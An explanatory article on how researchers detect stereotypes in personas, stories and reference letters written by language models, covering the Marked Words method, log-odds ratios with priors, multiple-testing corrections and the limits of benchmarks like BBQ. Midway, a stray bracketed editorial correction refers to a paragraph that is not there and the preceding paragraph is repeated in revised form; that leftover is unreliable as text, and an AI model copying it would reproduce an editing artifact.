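# Stereotypes in personas, stories and reference letters written by language models

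## What counts as a stereotype in free text, and why standard bias tests can miss it

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to avoid openly prejudiced statements, and the models mostly do. But when they write freely about people, their descriptions often vary with the person's gender, race or other social group, in ways that tend to follow familiar stereotypes. Most of the research looks at reference letters, stories and personas (short descriptions of an imagined person).

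In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to write one reference letter for Kelly, a 22-year-old female student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and another for Joseph, a 22-year-old male student there. The requests gave no other details about either student, so ChatGPT had to make up the rest. It wrote that Kelly had strong "interpersonal skills" and was a "well-liked member" of the academic community, while it called Joseph a "natural leader" and a "role model" for his peers.

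Social psychologists call these two vocabularies agentic and communal. Agentic language is about leading, achieving and asserting oneself, and communal language is about warmth, helping and getting on with others. The stereotype is that men are agentic and women are communal. Wan and colleagues take the distinction from research on human-written letters, in which agentic traits include influencing others and initiating tasks, and communal traits include accepting others' direction and maintaining relationships.

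A single pair of letters is weak evidence. Joseph's letter also praises his volunteering and his work in diverse teams, and Kelly's mentions her exceptional academic performance. Language models also generate text partly at random, so repeating the same two requests could well produce letters that describe Kelly as a leader and Joseph as well liked. To show a pattern, researchers send many matched prompts, which are identical except for the name, pronoun or group label being tested, and compare the two sets of responses.

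### Stereotypes and markedness

In open-ended generation, a model writes free text in answer to a request instead of choosing among given answers or filling in a blank. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), a study of personas written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, defines stereotypes as traits that earlier research has documented as broadly associated with a group, in ways that reinforce existing social hierarchies. For example, people broadly associate old age with retirement, but under this definition the association is a stereotype only if it helps keep old people in a lower social position.

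A stereotype can also be positive, which means that people attribute a favourable trait to someone because of her group, such as "resilient" for a Black woman. Although the word is a compliment on its own, the worry is that it describes the group rather than the woman, and that readers who learn to expect resilience from Black women may also expect them to put up with more.

Text can also contain anti-stereotypes, traits that contradict a group's stereotype, but these do less to counter stereotyping than one might hope. Cheng and colleagues found the word "independent" only in portrayals of women. A writer who describes only women as independent is treating independence as ordinary in men and noteworthy in women.

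The concept behind this observation is markedness, which comes from grammar. English forms most plurals by adding -s to the singular, so the plural is the marked form and the singular the unmarked one. Cheng and colleagues recount that the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss extended the idea beyond grammar in 1963, and that the linguist Linda Waugh applied it to social categories in 1982. Waugh noted that masculinity tends to be the default gender, and that US texts usually refer to White people without mentioning race but often label everyone else. For example, if a news report has "a man" in one paragraph and "a Black man" in the next, most American readers will picture the first man as White. A group is unmarked when writers treat it as the default and leave it unmentioned, and marked when they name it and describe it as different from the default.

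Defaults depend on the place and the language. Cheng and colleagues use "White" and "man" because earlier studies had found those defaults in English web text, from which the models learn. A study of Hindi or Arabic texts would have to establish its own defaults. Markedness gives researchers a basis for comparison. They can look for words that appear in a portrait of an Asian woman but not in portraits of White people or of men, rather than checking the portrait against a list of known prejudices.

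### Why one text looks harmless

Suppose a model writes reference letters for 200 men and 200 women with matching records, and calls 60 of the men and 30 of the women natural leaders. (These numbers are invented.) A sensible teacher might have written any one of these letters, so the difference shows up only when someone compares the counts for men and women. A woman whose letter praises her teamwork can't tell from it that a man with her record would have been twice as likely to be called a leader, and neither can the person who reads her application.

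Real differences can be much smaller than that. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, analysed more than 62,000 short bedtime stories that 16 models wrote for a daughter or a son. Stories for sons contained more agentic words, but the gap was less than half a word in a 150-word story, which is too small for a parent to notice on a given night.

A check that looks at outputs one at a time will therefore pass nearly all of them. In *StereoTales*, a study of stories by 23 recent models, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) criticize much of the earlier work on free writing for scoring texts individually and looking for overtly harmful ones, which modern models rarely produce. A single story about a woman with an administrative job is unobjectionable, but it is a problem if a model gives its female characters such jobs at twice the general rate, which only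 a large set of stories can reveal.

### Recognition tests and free writing

Most standard bias tests do not involve free writing. The best known is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. Each item is a short passage about two people from different groups, followed by a question and three possible answers, one of which amounts to "unknown". In half of the items, the passage leaves the question open, and "unknown" is correct. In the other half, the passage contains the answer, which may agree with the stereotype or go against it. A model does badly if it relies on the stereotype.

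The newest models hardly ever do. Le Jeune and colleagues cite a score of 99.7% on BBQ for Claude Opus, which they did not measure themselves. They count Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 among the models that have saturated tests of this kind, meaning that the scores have almost no room left to rise. Developers still use the test, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has a section on it.

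A near-perfect score shows that a model can recognise when a question invites a stereotype and avoid using one, which is useful. But free writing has no "unknown" option. A model asked for a letter about Kelly has to mention some traits, and what it has learned about women students can determine which ones. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, add that few users would ever ask a model to guess whether some unspecified girl or boy is better at maths. They call such tests "trick tests", and note that Google and Anthropic had both presented a lower BBQ bias score as progress over their earlier models.

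Lum and colleagues tried to find out whether short tests predict what happens in longer texts, focusing on gender and occupation. They named their alternative to short tests RUTEd, for Realistic Use and Tangible Effects. They adapted their short test from one in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, rather than using BBQ. The model receives an occupation and the word "is", as in "accountant is", and the researchers measure the probability that the next word is male ("he", "his", "boy") or female ("she", "her", "girl"). They used forty occupations, half with a majority of women and half with a majority of men.

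They then asked for three kinds of longer text about the same forty occupations: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a persona of someone in the job who uses an AI product, and a very short paragraph for someone learning English. They ran each request 30 or 64 times, depending on the model. They classified a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and as female otherwise, excluding texts with no gendered pronouns.

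Three formulas turn the results into scores. In these formulas, *m* is the male share of texts or of next-word probability for an occupation, and *f* is the female share.

- Neutrality is the average of |*m* − *f*| over all occupations. It is 0 if every job splits evenly.
- Skew is the average of *m* − *f* with the sign kept, so it registers a general lean towards men or towards women.
- Stereotype is the average of the stereotypical share minus the anti-stereotypical share, where the stereotypical gender is the one that holds most of the jobs in reality.

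The three scores can disagree completely. A model that writes nine in ten nurses as women and nine in ten carpenters as men, and follows the same pattern for other jobs, scores 0.8 on neutrality, 0 on skew and 0.8 on stereotype. A model that makes everybody a woman scores 1 on neutrality, −1 on skew and 0 on stereotype. Which model is least biased therefore depends on the definition of bias, even before short and long texts are compared.

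For that comparison, Lum and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on the short test and again by their scores on each kind of longer text. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Longer text | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
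| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Paragraphs for English learners | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations with the short test average 0.12, and none is statistically significant. The model that scored as least biased on the short test was not the least biased on any of the nine longer measures. The longer texts did not predict one another either. Averaged over the three formulas, the correlations between them ran from 0.04 to 0.18, so a model that does well on bedtime stories may do badly on personas. The researchers also reworded the prompts for the Llama-2 models, using ten versions of the short test and ten of each longer request, and the correlations with the short test stayed low. Rewording changed the short test's scores more than the others, which is another weakness of the test.

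The comparison is probably weaker evidence than the abstract suggests, because it covers only seven models (three sizes of Llama-2 and four of Flan-PaLM). It excludes GPT-4 and Mixtral because their providers did not release the next-word probabilities that the short test needs.

[Correction: the paragraph just above, beginning "How much weight", slipped into the first person. Delete it; the next paragraph replaces it.]

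The abstract's claims are stronger than the data support. The comparison covers only seven models, all from 2022 and 2023: three sizes of Llama-2 and four of Flan-PaLM. It leaves out GPT-4 and Mixtral because their providers did not release the next-word probabilities that the short test needs. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the comparison could easily have missed a real link of moderate strength. Picking the wrong model nine times out of nine is also weak evidence, because random guessing among seven models would do the same about a quarter of the time. The pronoun count measures only who gets which job, so it would miss a model that assigned jobs evenly but described every female engineer as warm and every male one as brilliant.

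The data do support Lum and colleagues' conclusion that there is not yet evidence to justify using short tests as stand-ins for real use. They did not test BBQ, but Le Jeune and colleagues provide more direct evidence about it. They found harmful associations in the stories of all 23 models, including those that score near the maximum on BBQ.

### Difference and harm

All of these scores measure whether texts differ by group, but showing that the difference harms anyone takes other evidence. Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of harm. Representational harm is demeaning a group or reducing its members to a type, and it can occur even if nobody loses anything tangible. Allocational harm is the loss of jobs, money or other goods. The letters for Kelly and Joseph could involve both, since they repeat an old stereotype of women and might also keep a real applicant from getting a place.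 Wan and colleagues cite research on human-written letters in which readers found applicants more hireable when they were described in agentic language, but that research doesn't show how ChatGPT's letters affect anyone's chances.

Some differences are plainly harmless. The models in Le Jeune and colleagues' study also link old age with retirement, and hardly anyone would object to that. To avoid deciding such cases themselves, the researchers asked 247 people in the UK which associations reinforce a harmful stereotype. Cheng and colleagues instead include harm in their definition, through the clause about hierarchy. Both approaches have drawbacks. A British panel may not recognise a term that is a slur only in Hindi, and researchers who use a definition that refers to hierarchy must judge for themselves which traits uphold it.

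Muthukumarana and colleagues distinguish between differences in stories for daughters and sons, differences that fit gender stereotypes, and restrictions on the opportunities that the stories show a child. Their standard is that if a request does not mention a child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically narrow the roles and activities on offer. Word counts can establish that the stories differ and that the difference fits a stereotype, but not that opportunities are restricted, because the counts combine all the characters in a story. "Brave" counts the same whether the heroine is brave or is waiting for a brave brother to rescue her.

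## How the words that distinguish one group's texts are found

Cheng and colleagues compared personas with a method called Marked Words. Researchers first choose a marked group and one or more unmarked groups to compare it with. A language model writes many texts about each group from matched prompts, and a program counts every word in each set. A statistical test then identifies the words that are significantly more frequent in the texts about the marked group. If there are two unmarked groups, the method keeps only the words that are significantly more frequent in both comparisons.

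Cheng and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 90 personas from each model for each of 15 groups (five races or ethnicities combined with three genders). To find the words that mark Asian people, they compared the personas of Asian people with those of White people. They compared the personas of Asian women separately with those of White people of every gender and with those of men of every race.

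### Odds ratios and rare words

In an invented example, "delicate" occurs 30 times in 10,000 words about Asian women and 3 times in 10,000 words about White people. The odds of a word are its count divided by the count of all other words, so the odds of "delicate" are 30/9,970 in the first set and 3/9,997 in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 10. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the word is equally common in both sets.

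The result depends heavily on the three occurrences in the texts about White people. With only one occurrence, the odds ratio would be about 30, and with none it would be infinite. A model that generates text partly at random could easily produce any of these counts.

*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) shows how ranking words by odds ratio can put obscure words at the top of the list. The paper compares Democratic and Republican speeches about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. The odds of a Republican using "baby" or a related form were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which makes sense. But the odds ratio for "April" was 7.4, so it ranked as more Republican than "baby". Words that only one party had used had infinite odds ratios and ranked highest. Adding a small amount to every count removed the infinities, but the top of the list still consisted of obscure words.

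If one party's percentages are subtracted from the other's, very common words dominate the list instead, because even a small chance fluctuation in "the" or "to" amounts to a lot of words. Ignoring all words below some minimum count doesn't help much either. Monroe and colleagues cite a list in the book *Freakonomics* of the baby names that best signal educated parents. A name had to occur at least ten times to qualify, and they suspect that the top names, such as Lucienne and Dov, occurred hardly more often than that.

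Plain odds ratios are more reliable when each count covers many words. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), a study of messages that language models aimed at men and women of different ages, uses them for categories of stereotypical words, with 1 added to each count. A category usually has far more occurrences than a single word, so one or two extra occurrences barely change the ratio. But someone has to draw up the categories beforehand, as with the word dictionaries that researchers use on reference letters.

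### The log-odds ratio with a prior

Monroe and colleagues made three changes to the odds ratio. They took its logarithm, added a prior, and divided the result by its uncertainty.

The logarithm makes the measure symmetrical. A word with an odds ratio of 10 gets a score of 2.3, and swapping the two sets of texts changes the odds ratio to 0.1 and the score to −2.3.

A prior is an assumption about how common a word is, made before comparing the groups. Here it works like a passage of imaginary text that the researcher adds to both sets. If "delicate" occurs 10 times in 10,000 words of background text, each set gets 10,000 extra words, 10 of which are "delicate". This pulls the word's frequency in both sets towards the background rate, with little effect on a word that has hundreds of real occurrences and a large effect on a word that has three. This type of prior is called an informative Dirichlet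 prior. The Dirichlet distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about proportions that add up to 1, such as each word's share of a text. "Informative" means that the prior reflects how common each word is in practice, instead of adding the same small number to every count.

The formula is

δ = log[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + a₀ − y₁ − a)] − log[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + a₀ − y₂ − a)]

where y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two sets, n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of words in them, a is the word's count in the background text, and a₀ is the length of the background text. Without the prior, δ (delta) is just the logarithm of the plain odds ratio.

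The last step is to allow for uncertainty. The variance of δ, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is approximately

1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)

so it is large if either count is small. Dividing δ by the square root of the variance gives the z-score. If there is no real difference between the groups, z will exceed 1.96 about 2.5% of the time. Marked Words treats a word as significant if its z-score is above that threshold.

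With the prior added, the counts for "delicate" are 40 in 20,000 words about Asian women and 13 in 20,000 words about White people. The odds ratio falls from 10 to 3.1, and δ is 1.13. The variance is 1/40 + 1/13, or 0.102, and its square root is 0.32, so z is about 3.5. Suppose that "delicate" also occurs 12 times in 10,000 words about men. The difference from men is smaller, but z is still about 2.3, so the word passes both comparisons and the method keeps it.

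By contrast, the method drops a rarer word that occurs 3 times in the texts about Asian women, never in those about White people, and once in the background text. Its plain odds ratio is infinite, but its z-score of about 1.2 is too low.

| Comparison | Counts | a | Plain odds ratio | Odds ratio with prior | δ | Variance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delicate": Asian women and White people | 30 and 3 | 10 | 10.0 | 3.1 | 1.13 | 0.102 | 3.5 |
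| "Delicate": Asian women and men | 30 and 12 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.070 | 2.3 |
| Rare word: Asian women and White people | 3 and 0 | 1 | infinite | 4.0 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.2 |

The informative prior also works on real text. When Monroe and colleagues ranked words from Senate speeches by z-score with an uninformative prior, the most Republican words still included "the", "of" and "be". With the informative prior, words like "infant" and "brutal" replaced them.

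The amount of background text the researcher adds can also change the result. If the background text in the example were ten times as long, with 100 occurrences of "delicate" in 100,000 words, the z-score against White people would fall from 3.5 to 1.8 and the word would no longer count as distinctive. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), a study of stories about caste and religion, uses all of its stories as the background and their total length as a₀, so the prior always outweighs either of the two sets being compared. A prior this strong guards well against chance findings but can hide real differences.

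### Words for combined groups

Cheng and colleagues write that requiring a word to pass every comparison accounts for patterns that arise only for combined groups. Asian women, for example, may face stereotypes that apply neither to Asian men nor to White women.

The rule also admits words that are not specific to the group. Given enough text, a word that a model uses equally often for all women and never for anyone else will pass both comparisons for Asian women, although it has nothing to do with being Asian. Women make up a third of the White personas, so the word is three times as common in the personas of Asian women as in those of White people, and it never occurs in the personas of men. This is why the published list for Asian women includes "she" and "her", along with "Asian". Finding words specific to Asian women would require comparing their personas with those of White women and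 with those of Asian men. The same 15 sets of personas would allow that, but each set is smaller than the pooled ones, so the test would miss more words.

### Two cross-checks

Cheng and colleagues compared their lists with the results of two other methods.

One method used support vector machines, programs that learn to sort examples into two classes. Each was trained to tell one group's personas from all the others. Pronouns and explicit mentions of gender, race or ethnicity were removed before training so that the programs couldn't rely on words like "Asian" or "her". Each program received only the relative frequency of each remaining word, learned a weight for each word, and used the weighted total to classify a persona. The words with the largest weights best identify the group.

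Cheng and colleagues trained these classifiers on 80% of the personas and tested them on the other 20%. The average accuracy was 96% for GPT-4's personas and 92% for GPT-3.5's, and they conclude that the groups are easy to tell apart. These figures are less impressive than they look, because they average over groups of very different sizes. One persona in 15 is of an Asian woman, so a classifier that labelled every persona "not an Asian woman" would be right 93% of the time. A classifier for one of the three genders would be right 67% of the time if it labelled every persona as not of that gender.

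Monroe and colleagues object to using classifiers to find distinguishing words. A classifier predicts a senator's party from his words, but his party influences his words rather than the reverse, and it is already known. The same is true of personas, since the prompt states the group. The objection is weaker here because Cheng and colleagues used the classifiers only to check a list of words they had found another way.

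The other method was Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of word frequencies differ. It compares each set with the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, the total runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for sets that have no words in common. Each word contributes

½ [p log₂(p/m) + q log₂(q/m)]

where p and q are its shares of the two sets and m is the average of p and q. In the comparison with White people, "delicate" contributes about 0.0009. The rare word with 3 occurrences against 0 contributes about a sixth as much, so it ranks well below "delicate", but nothing in the formula shows that its three occurrences might be chance. Cheng and colleagues took the top ten words for each group.

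The three methods largely agreed on the top words, which is good evidence that the lists don't depend on one formula. But all three used the same personas and ignored word order, so they could agree even if the personas were flawed or word order mattered.

### Thousands of tests at once

A threshold of 1.96 is reasonable for a single word chosen in advance, but Marked Words tests every word in the texts, which creates a multiple-comparisons problem. If none of 5,000 words really differs between the groups and the tests are independent, about 125 words (2.5%) will still pass. Some of them will probably look meaningful to a researcher who expects stereotypes.

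Several features of the method reduce chance findings. The prior pulls z-scores towards zero, so fewer than 2.5% of words should pass by chance. For a combined group, such as Asian women, a word must pass two comparisons. Both comparisons use the same texts about Asian women, so they are not independent. The number of the 5,000 words that would pass both by chance is therefore between about 3, the number expected if the comparisons were independent, and 125.

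Repeating the study with another model is a further safeguard, and Cheng and colleagues highlight the words that were significant for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on the same 600 school essays while varying what the prompt said about the student, for example that the student was Black or White. They kept a word only if it occurred at least 30 times, had a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96, and was significant for more than one model. If chance findings are independent across models, requiring significance for at least two of the four cuts the expected number of chance findings from 125 to about 18.

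The simplest formal correction is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of error by the number of tests. For 5,000 words, it raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to about 4.4. This limits the chance of even one false finding in the whole list, but many real differences also fail to reach the threshold. "Delicate", with z-scores of 3.5 and 2.3, would not reach it.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the words that the researcher keeps. If that limit is 5%, a list of 200 words may contain about 10 false ones. The correction uses p-values. A word's p-value is the probability of getting a z-score at least as high as the observed one if there were no real difference. The researcher

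- sorts the words from the smallest p-value to the largest,
- multiplies each word's rank by 5% and divides by the number of tests, to get that word's limit,
- finds the last word in the order whose p-value is within its limit, and keeps that word and all those before it.

In its weaker comparison, the one with men, "delicate" has a p-value of about 0.012. With 5,000 tests, the limit reaches 0.012 only at around rank 1,200, so "delicate" would pass only if about 1,200 words did, nearly a quarter of the vocabulary. If the researcher had chosen "delicate" in advance because of an existing stereotype about Asian women, the researcher would not have needed to correct for the other 4,999 words, and 0.012 would be quite good evidence.

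How much a correction for multiple tests changes depends on how strong the results were to begin with. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) reports 720 tests of whether a model's exam answers changed with its persona's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Only 5 were significant, fewer than the 36 or so expected by chance at the usual 5% level, and 2 remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. The researchers corrected for the number of tests within each type of persona, not for all 720, because they weren't comparing across types. Which tests to group together is a judgement, and correcting for fewer tests at a time makes the correction milder.

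*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) tested how responses to news headlines varied with a persona's demographic group. Before correction, 281 of 368 results were significant. After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 276 remained significant, and 222 did after the Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni that loses fewer real effects. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) uses the same two corrections and gives more weight to an effect's size and whether it recurs across models than to individual p-values.

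Researchers can also apply these corrections to individual words. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) compared the answers models gave to users with different Chilean names, and used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for their word-level log-odds tests. They also recommend choosing the measures before seeing the results, since reporting only the significant ones produces false positives too. Cheng and colleagues and Tan and colleagues used the uncorrected threshold of 1.96. Their lists put the highest z-scores first, so the words at the top are the least likely to be chance findings, but those near the bottom deserve some doubt.

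The variance formula also treats every word as a separate random draw, a problem that correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix. Suppose the 10,000 words about Asian women come from 100 personas of 100 words each. The 30 occurrences of "delicate" might come from 30 personas that use it once, or from 6 that use it five times. The z-score is 3.5 either way, but the second case is much weaker evidence. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, notes that this clustering leads to false positives and proposes treating whole documents as the units instead of words. In such a permutation test, a program shuffles the group labels among the personas many times and recalculates the score after each shuffle. If the shuffled labels often produce a score as high as the real one, the difference may well be due to chance.

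### Significant differences and large ones

A high z-score doesn't mean a difference is large. Kilgarriff (2005) points out that people never choose words at random, so two collections of text are never exactly alike, and with enough text almost any difference becomes significant. If a word occurs 110 times in 100,000 words about one group and 100 times in 100,000 about another, z is about 0.7 without a prior. With a hundred times as much text and the same frequencies, z is about 6.9, although the word is still only 10% more common.

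The share of texts that contain a word is easier to interpret. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) uses marked words to find stereotyped vocabulary in models' self-descriptions and calculates the share of descriptions that contain these words. This share was consistently lower when the prompt used a name or an interview format.

Tan and colleagues instead measured what percentage of the words in each set of comments were among the 20 most distinctive words for a type of student. Comments written for that type of student are bound to score higher, because the researchers found the 20 words in those comments. Applying the list to new text is a fairer test, which Tan and colleagues did with comments for which the prompt gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Emily. Names associated with Black students still led to more of the words on the list for Black students, but names in general had smaller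 and less consistent effects than explicit labels.

### What depends on the researcher

The formula treats the two groups alike. Swapping Asian and White people changes only the sign of the z-score, and the words that mark White people are at the other end of the same list. The researcher makes one group the default by choosing it as the comparison, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the method requires this choice in advance. Their prompts also name the default group, for example by requesting a description of a White man, which departs from the idea that unmarked groups go unmentioned. Tan and colleagues used prompts that named the student's group and a baseline prompt with no information about the student. For race, they found the marked words by comparing with students identified as White in the prompt, but for English learners they compared with the baseline. The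 two kinds of comparison can give different words, since merely mentioning race may change how a model writes.

Counting words separately also discards their context. "She is not delicate" and "delicate negotiations" each add one to the count for "delicate". GPT-4's marked words for nonbinary people include the negations "not", "neither" and "nor". Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may be because the label "nonbinary" is itself a negation. A program that counts "resilient" and "resilience" as different words also gives each a lower z-score than the two would have together, because each occurs less often. Monroe and colleagues avoided this by reducing words to their stems before counting.

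Somebody then has to decide which words matter. GPT-4's list for nonbinary people has about 150 words, including "of", "as" and "towards", and the main table shows 20 of them. Monroe and colleagues admit that their z-scores don't clearly separate words that matter from words that don't. To do that, they suggest using a Laplace prior, which sets most differences to exactly zero unless the evidence is strong. When they applied it to senators' speeches congratulating sports teams, where one would expect no party difference, very few words remained. It takes much more computation, though.

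Tan and colleagues describe their selection in more detail than most. They removed common function words and words from the essay topics, such as "alien" and "landform", merged near-synonyms, and kept the 20 words with the highest z-scores. They then read each word in context and agreed on what it contributed to the comment. Each step is reasonable but could remove something important. Monroe and colleagues note, for example, that in the abortion debate a standard list of function words would have deleted "her". Because Tan and colleagues interpreted the words together, there is no way to know whether two people working separately would have reached the same conclusions.

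Tan and colleagues also found that their word lists varied with the topic of the essay. The 600 essays covered two topics, community service and a rock formation on Mars. When the researchers analysed the topics separately, the top words for attributes such as low achievement or lack of motivation overlapped by 63 to 72%, but those for race and gender overlapped by only 24 to 38%. Many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms, so the themes may be more stable than the words. But a list of marked words for a racial group or for women may still differ considerably from one kind of text to another.

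## Personas written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: favourable words, stereotyped portraits

Cheng and colleagues sent each model each of six prompts 15 times per group, which produced 90 personas per group from each model and 2,700 in all. GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) wrote half of them in December 2022, and GPT-4 wrote the other half in May 2023. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

The races or ethnicities were Asian, Black, Latine (a gender-neutral form of Latino and Latina), Middle Eastern and White, and the genders were man, woman and nonbinary person. All six prompts name the group. Four only ask for a description, for example "Describe a White man." The other two also tell the model not to state the group explicitly, and the longer one tells it to convince readers that a member of the group wrote the text.

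In one of GPT-4's personas, an Asian woman has almond-shaped eyes that convey "quiet strength and wisdom", and a petite frame that lets her go through life "without drawing unnecessary attention". In another, a White man looks in the mirror and notes that his pale skin reddens if he isn't careful with sunscreen.

### Comparison with texts written by people

Cheng and colleagues used texts from an earlier experiment to test whether the models stereotype more than people do. In *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal*, Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea (2022) asked Black and White Americans to describe themselves, and then to imagine being the other race, but the same gender, and describe themselves again. The prompt for the second task was the long one about convincing readers, which Cheng and colleagues later borrowed. Stereotypes were more common in the White participants'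 texts than in the Black participants', and most common when White participants wrote as Black people.

Cheng and colleagues scored the texts with lists of stereotypes from Ghavami and Peplau's *An Intersectional Analysis of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2013). Ghavami and Peplau had asked American undergraduates for the attributes of various ethnic groups and genders. The answers included "criminals", "loud" and "athletic" for Black people, and "rich", "intelligent" and "arrogant" for White people. The score is the average percentage of a text's words that are on the list for Black people or the list for White people.

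By this measure, both models' personas were more stereotyped than the texts people wrote. The comparison isn't exact, because Cheng and colleagues pooled the models' results from all six prompts, while the people who imagined another race saw only the long one. Pooling probably lowered the models' scores, since the long prompt comes close to asking for stereotypes and most of the others don't. But the models might also score higher just because they dwell on appearance, since a text about someone's looks is more likely to call him tall or athletic than a text about his job.

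As expected, GPT-4's Black personas contained more words from the Black list, and its White personas contained more from the White list. In GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, however, the White personas contained more words from the Black list than the Black personas did.

This is because the models never used the hostile words on the Black list, such as "criminal", "lazy", "violent" and "uneducated". They used only words from it that sound positive, such as "tall" and "athletic", which suit a flattering portrait of almost anybody. One GPT-3.5 persona begins by calling a White man "generally tall and athletic". In the selection of the students' answers reprinted in W. W. Norton's *Sexism and Stereotypes*, a textbook chapter, "tall" also appears under both Black men and White men.

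A fixed list also misses stereotypes that aren't on it. A 100-word portrait of a White man containing "tall" and "athletic" would get a Black-stereotype score of 2%, while a portrait of a Black woman that was only about her crown of hair and her ancestors' struggles could score zero. GPT-4 described one Black woman's hair as a crown inherited from "generations of strong Black women". Cheng and colleagues developed Marked Words to catch such language.

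The failure of the list also weakens the comparison with people. If most of the listed words in the models' texts are ones like "tall", a higher score may show only that the models' descriptions are more flattering. People used a wider range of the listed words, so their texts could score lower and still contain worse stereotypes.

### The words for each group

The table gives examples of the words that distinguished seven groups. It omits pronouns and group labels. The words in the second column were significant for both models.

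| Group | Both models | GPT-4 only | GPT-3.5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | beautiful, strength | resilience, natural, grace, crown, braids | resilient |
| Asian women | petite, almond-shaped | delicate, silky, golden | none |
| Middle Eastern women | hijab, abaya, modest, colorful | headscarf, covered, flowing, intricate | none |
| Latina women | vibrant | curves, curvaceous, rhythm, indigenous | none |
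| White people | blue, fair, blonde, pale | freckles, hazel, rosy, privileges | good |
| Men | tall, muscular, beard, sports | chiseled, well-groomed, soccer | friendly, easygoing, fishing |
| Nonbinary people | identity, norms, expectations, authentic | journey, self-discovery | acceptance, rights |

Some of these words are well-documented stereotypes. The students surveyed by Ghavami and Peplau described Latina women as curvy, Middle Eastern women as covered and White women as blond. But in the answers that W. W. Norton reprints, the students used "petite" for White women. They described Asian American women as "short", "quiet" and "shy", and said Black women are "loud" and "have an attitude", without mentioning resilience. Cheng and colleagues rely on other research for "petite" and "resilient", about how Western media portray Asian women and about the expectation that Black women be strong.

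### Tone

Cheng and colleagues measured the tone of the personas with VADER, a program that Hutto and Gilbert published in 2014. VADER scores a text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83, and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93.

These scores look more extreme than they are. VADER's dictionary gives each word a rating from −4 to 4. VADER adds up the ratings of the words in a text, with adjustments for things like negation, and converts the total *x* into a score with the formula *x*/√(*x*² + 15). Two or three warm words are enough for a total of 6, which gives a score of 0.84. A total of 10 gives 0.93, so a friendly paragraph will score close to 1. The averages also combine all 15 groups, so they can't show whether the models described some groups more favourably than others.

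When VADER scored the distinguishing words one at a time, their average was much lower, at 0.05. None was negative, so most must have scored zero or close to it. "Inoffensive" describes the lists more accurately than "favourable". "Beautiful" is praise, but "petite" and "curves" describe a body, and whether they are compliments depends on who says them and why.

When the prompt asked for a member of a group "that you dislike", the models' tone turned negative and the average score fell to −0.29. Cheng and colleagues used neutral prompts for the main study, partly because other tests for negative language already existed.

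### Compliments that set people apart

Cheng and colleagues argue that descriptions like these exoticize people, making them seem foreign and fascinating. The contrast is clearest in two personas by text-davinci-002, an older model which they found more stereotyped than text-davinci-003. In one, an Asian woman says she comes from "a land of rice fields, tea plantations and pagodas". In the other, written in answer to the same prompt, a White man works in an office, plays tennis and has two kids.

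The word lists contain a milder version of this contrast. "Culture", "heritage", "traditional" and "proud" distinguish several other ethnic groups from White people, and the lists for nonbinary people consist largely of words about gender. Cheng and colleagues call this essentialism, the idea that a few fixed traits fully define a group's members. They connect the words for Asian and Middle Eastern people with Orientalism, Edward Said's term for romantic and inaccurate Western images of the East, which helped to justify imperialism. They connect the words for Latina women with tropicalism, a media cliché of brown skin, bright colours and rhythmic music.

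The evidence is uneven. For tropicalism, "vibrant" is significant in both models and "rhythm" in GPT-4, but the clearest GPT-3.5 examples, "spicy" and "passionate", come from the classifier used as a cross-check and were not significant for Latina women under Marked Words. The claim that unmarked groups get neutral, everyday words depends on a few examples from GPT-3.5, such as "good" for White people and "friendly" for men. GPT-4's list for White people includes "privileges", which is not a neutral word.

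The best-supported example is resilience. Cheng and colleagues counted the personas that contained "resilient" or "resilience" and found that they mostly described Black women and other women of colour. The pattern held for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Counting personas also avoids the problems that variant forms and repeated words cause in the word lists.

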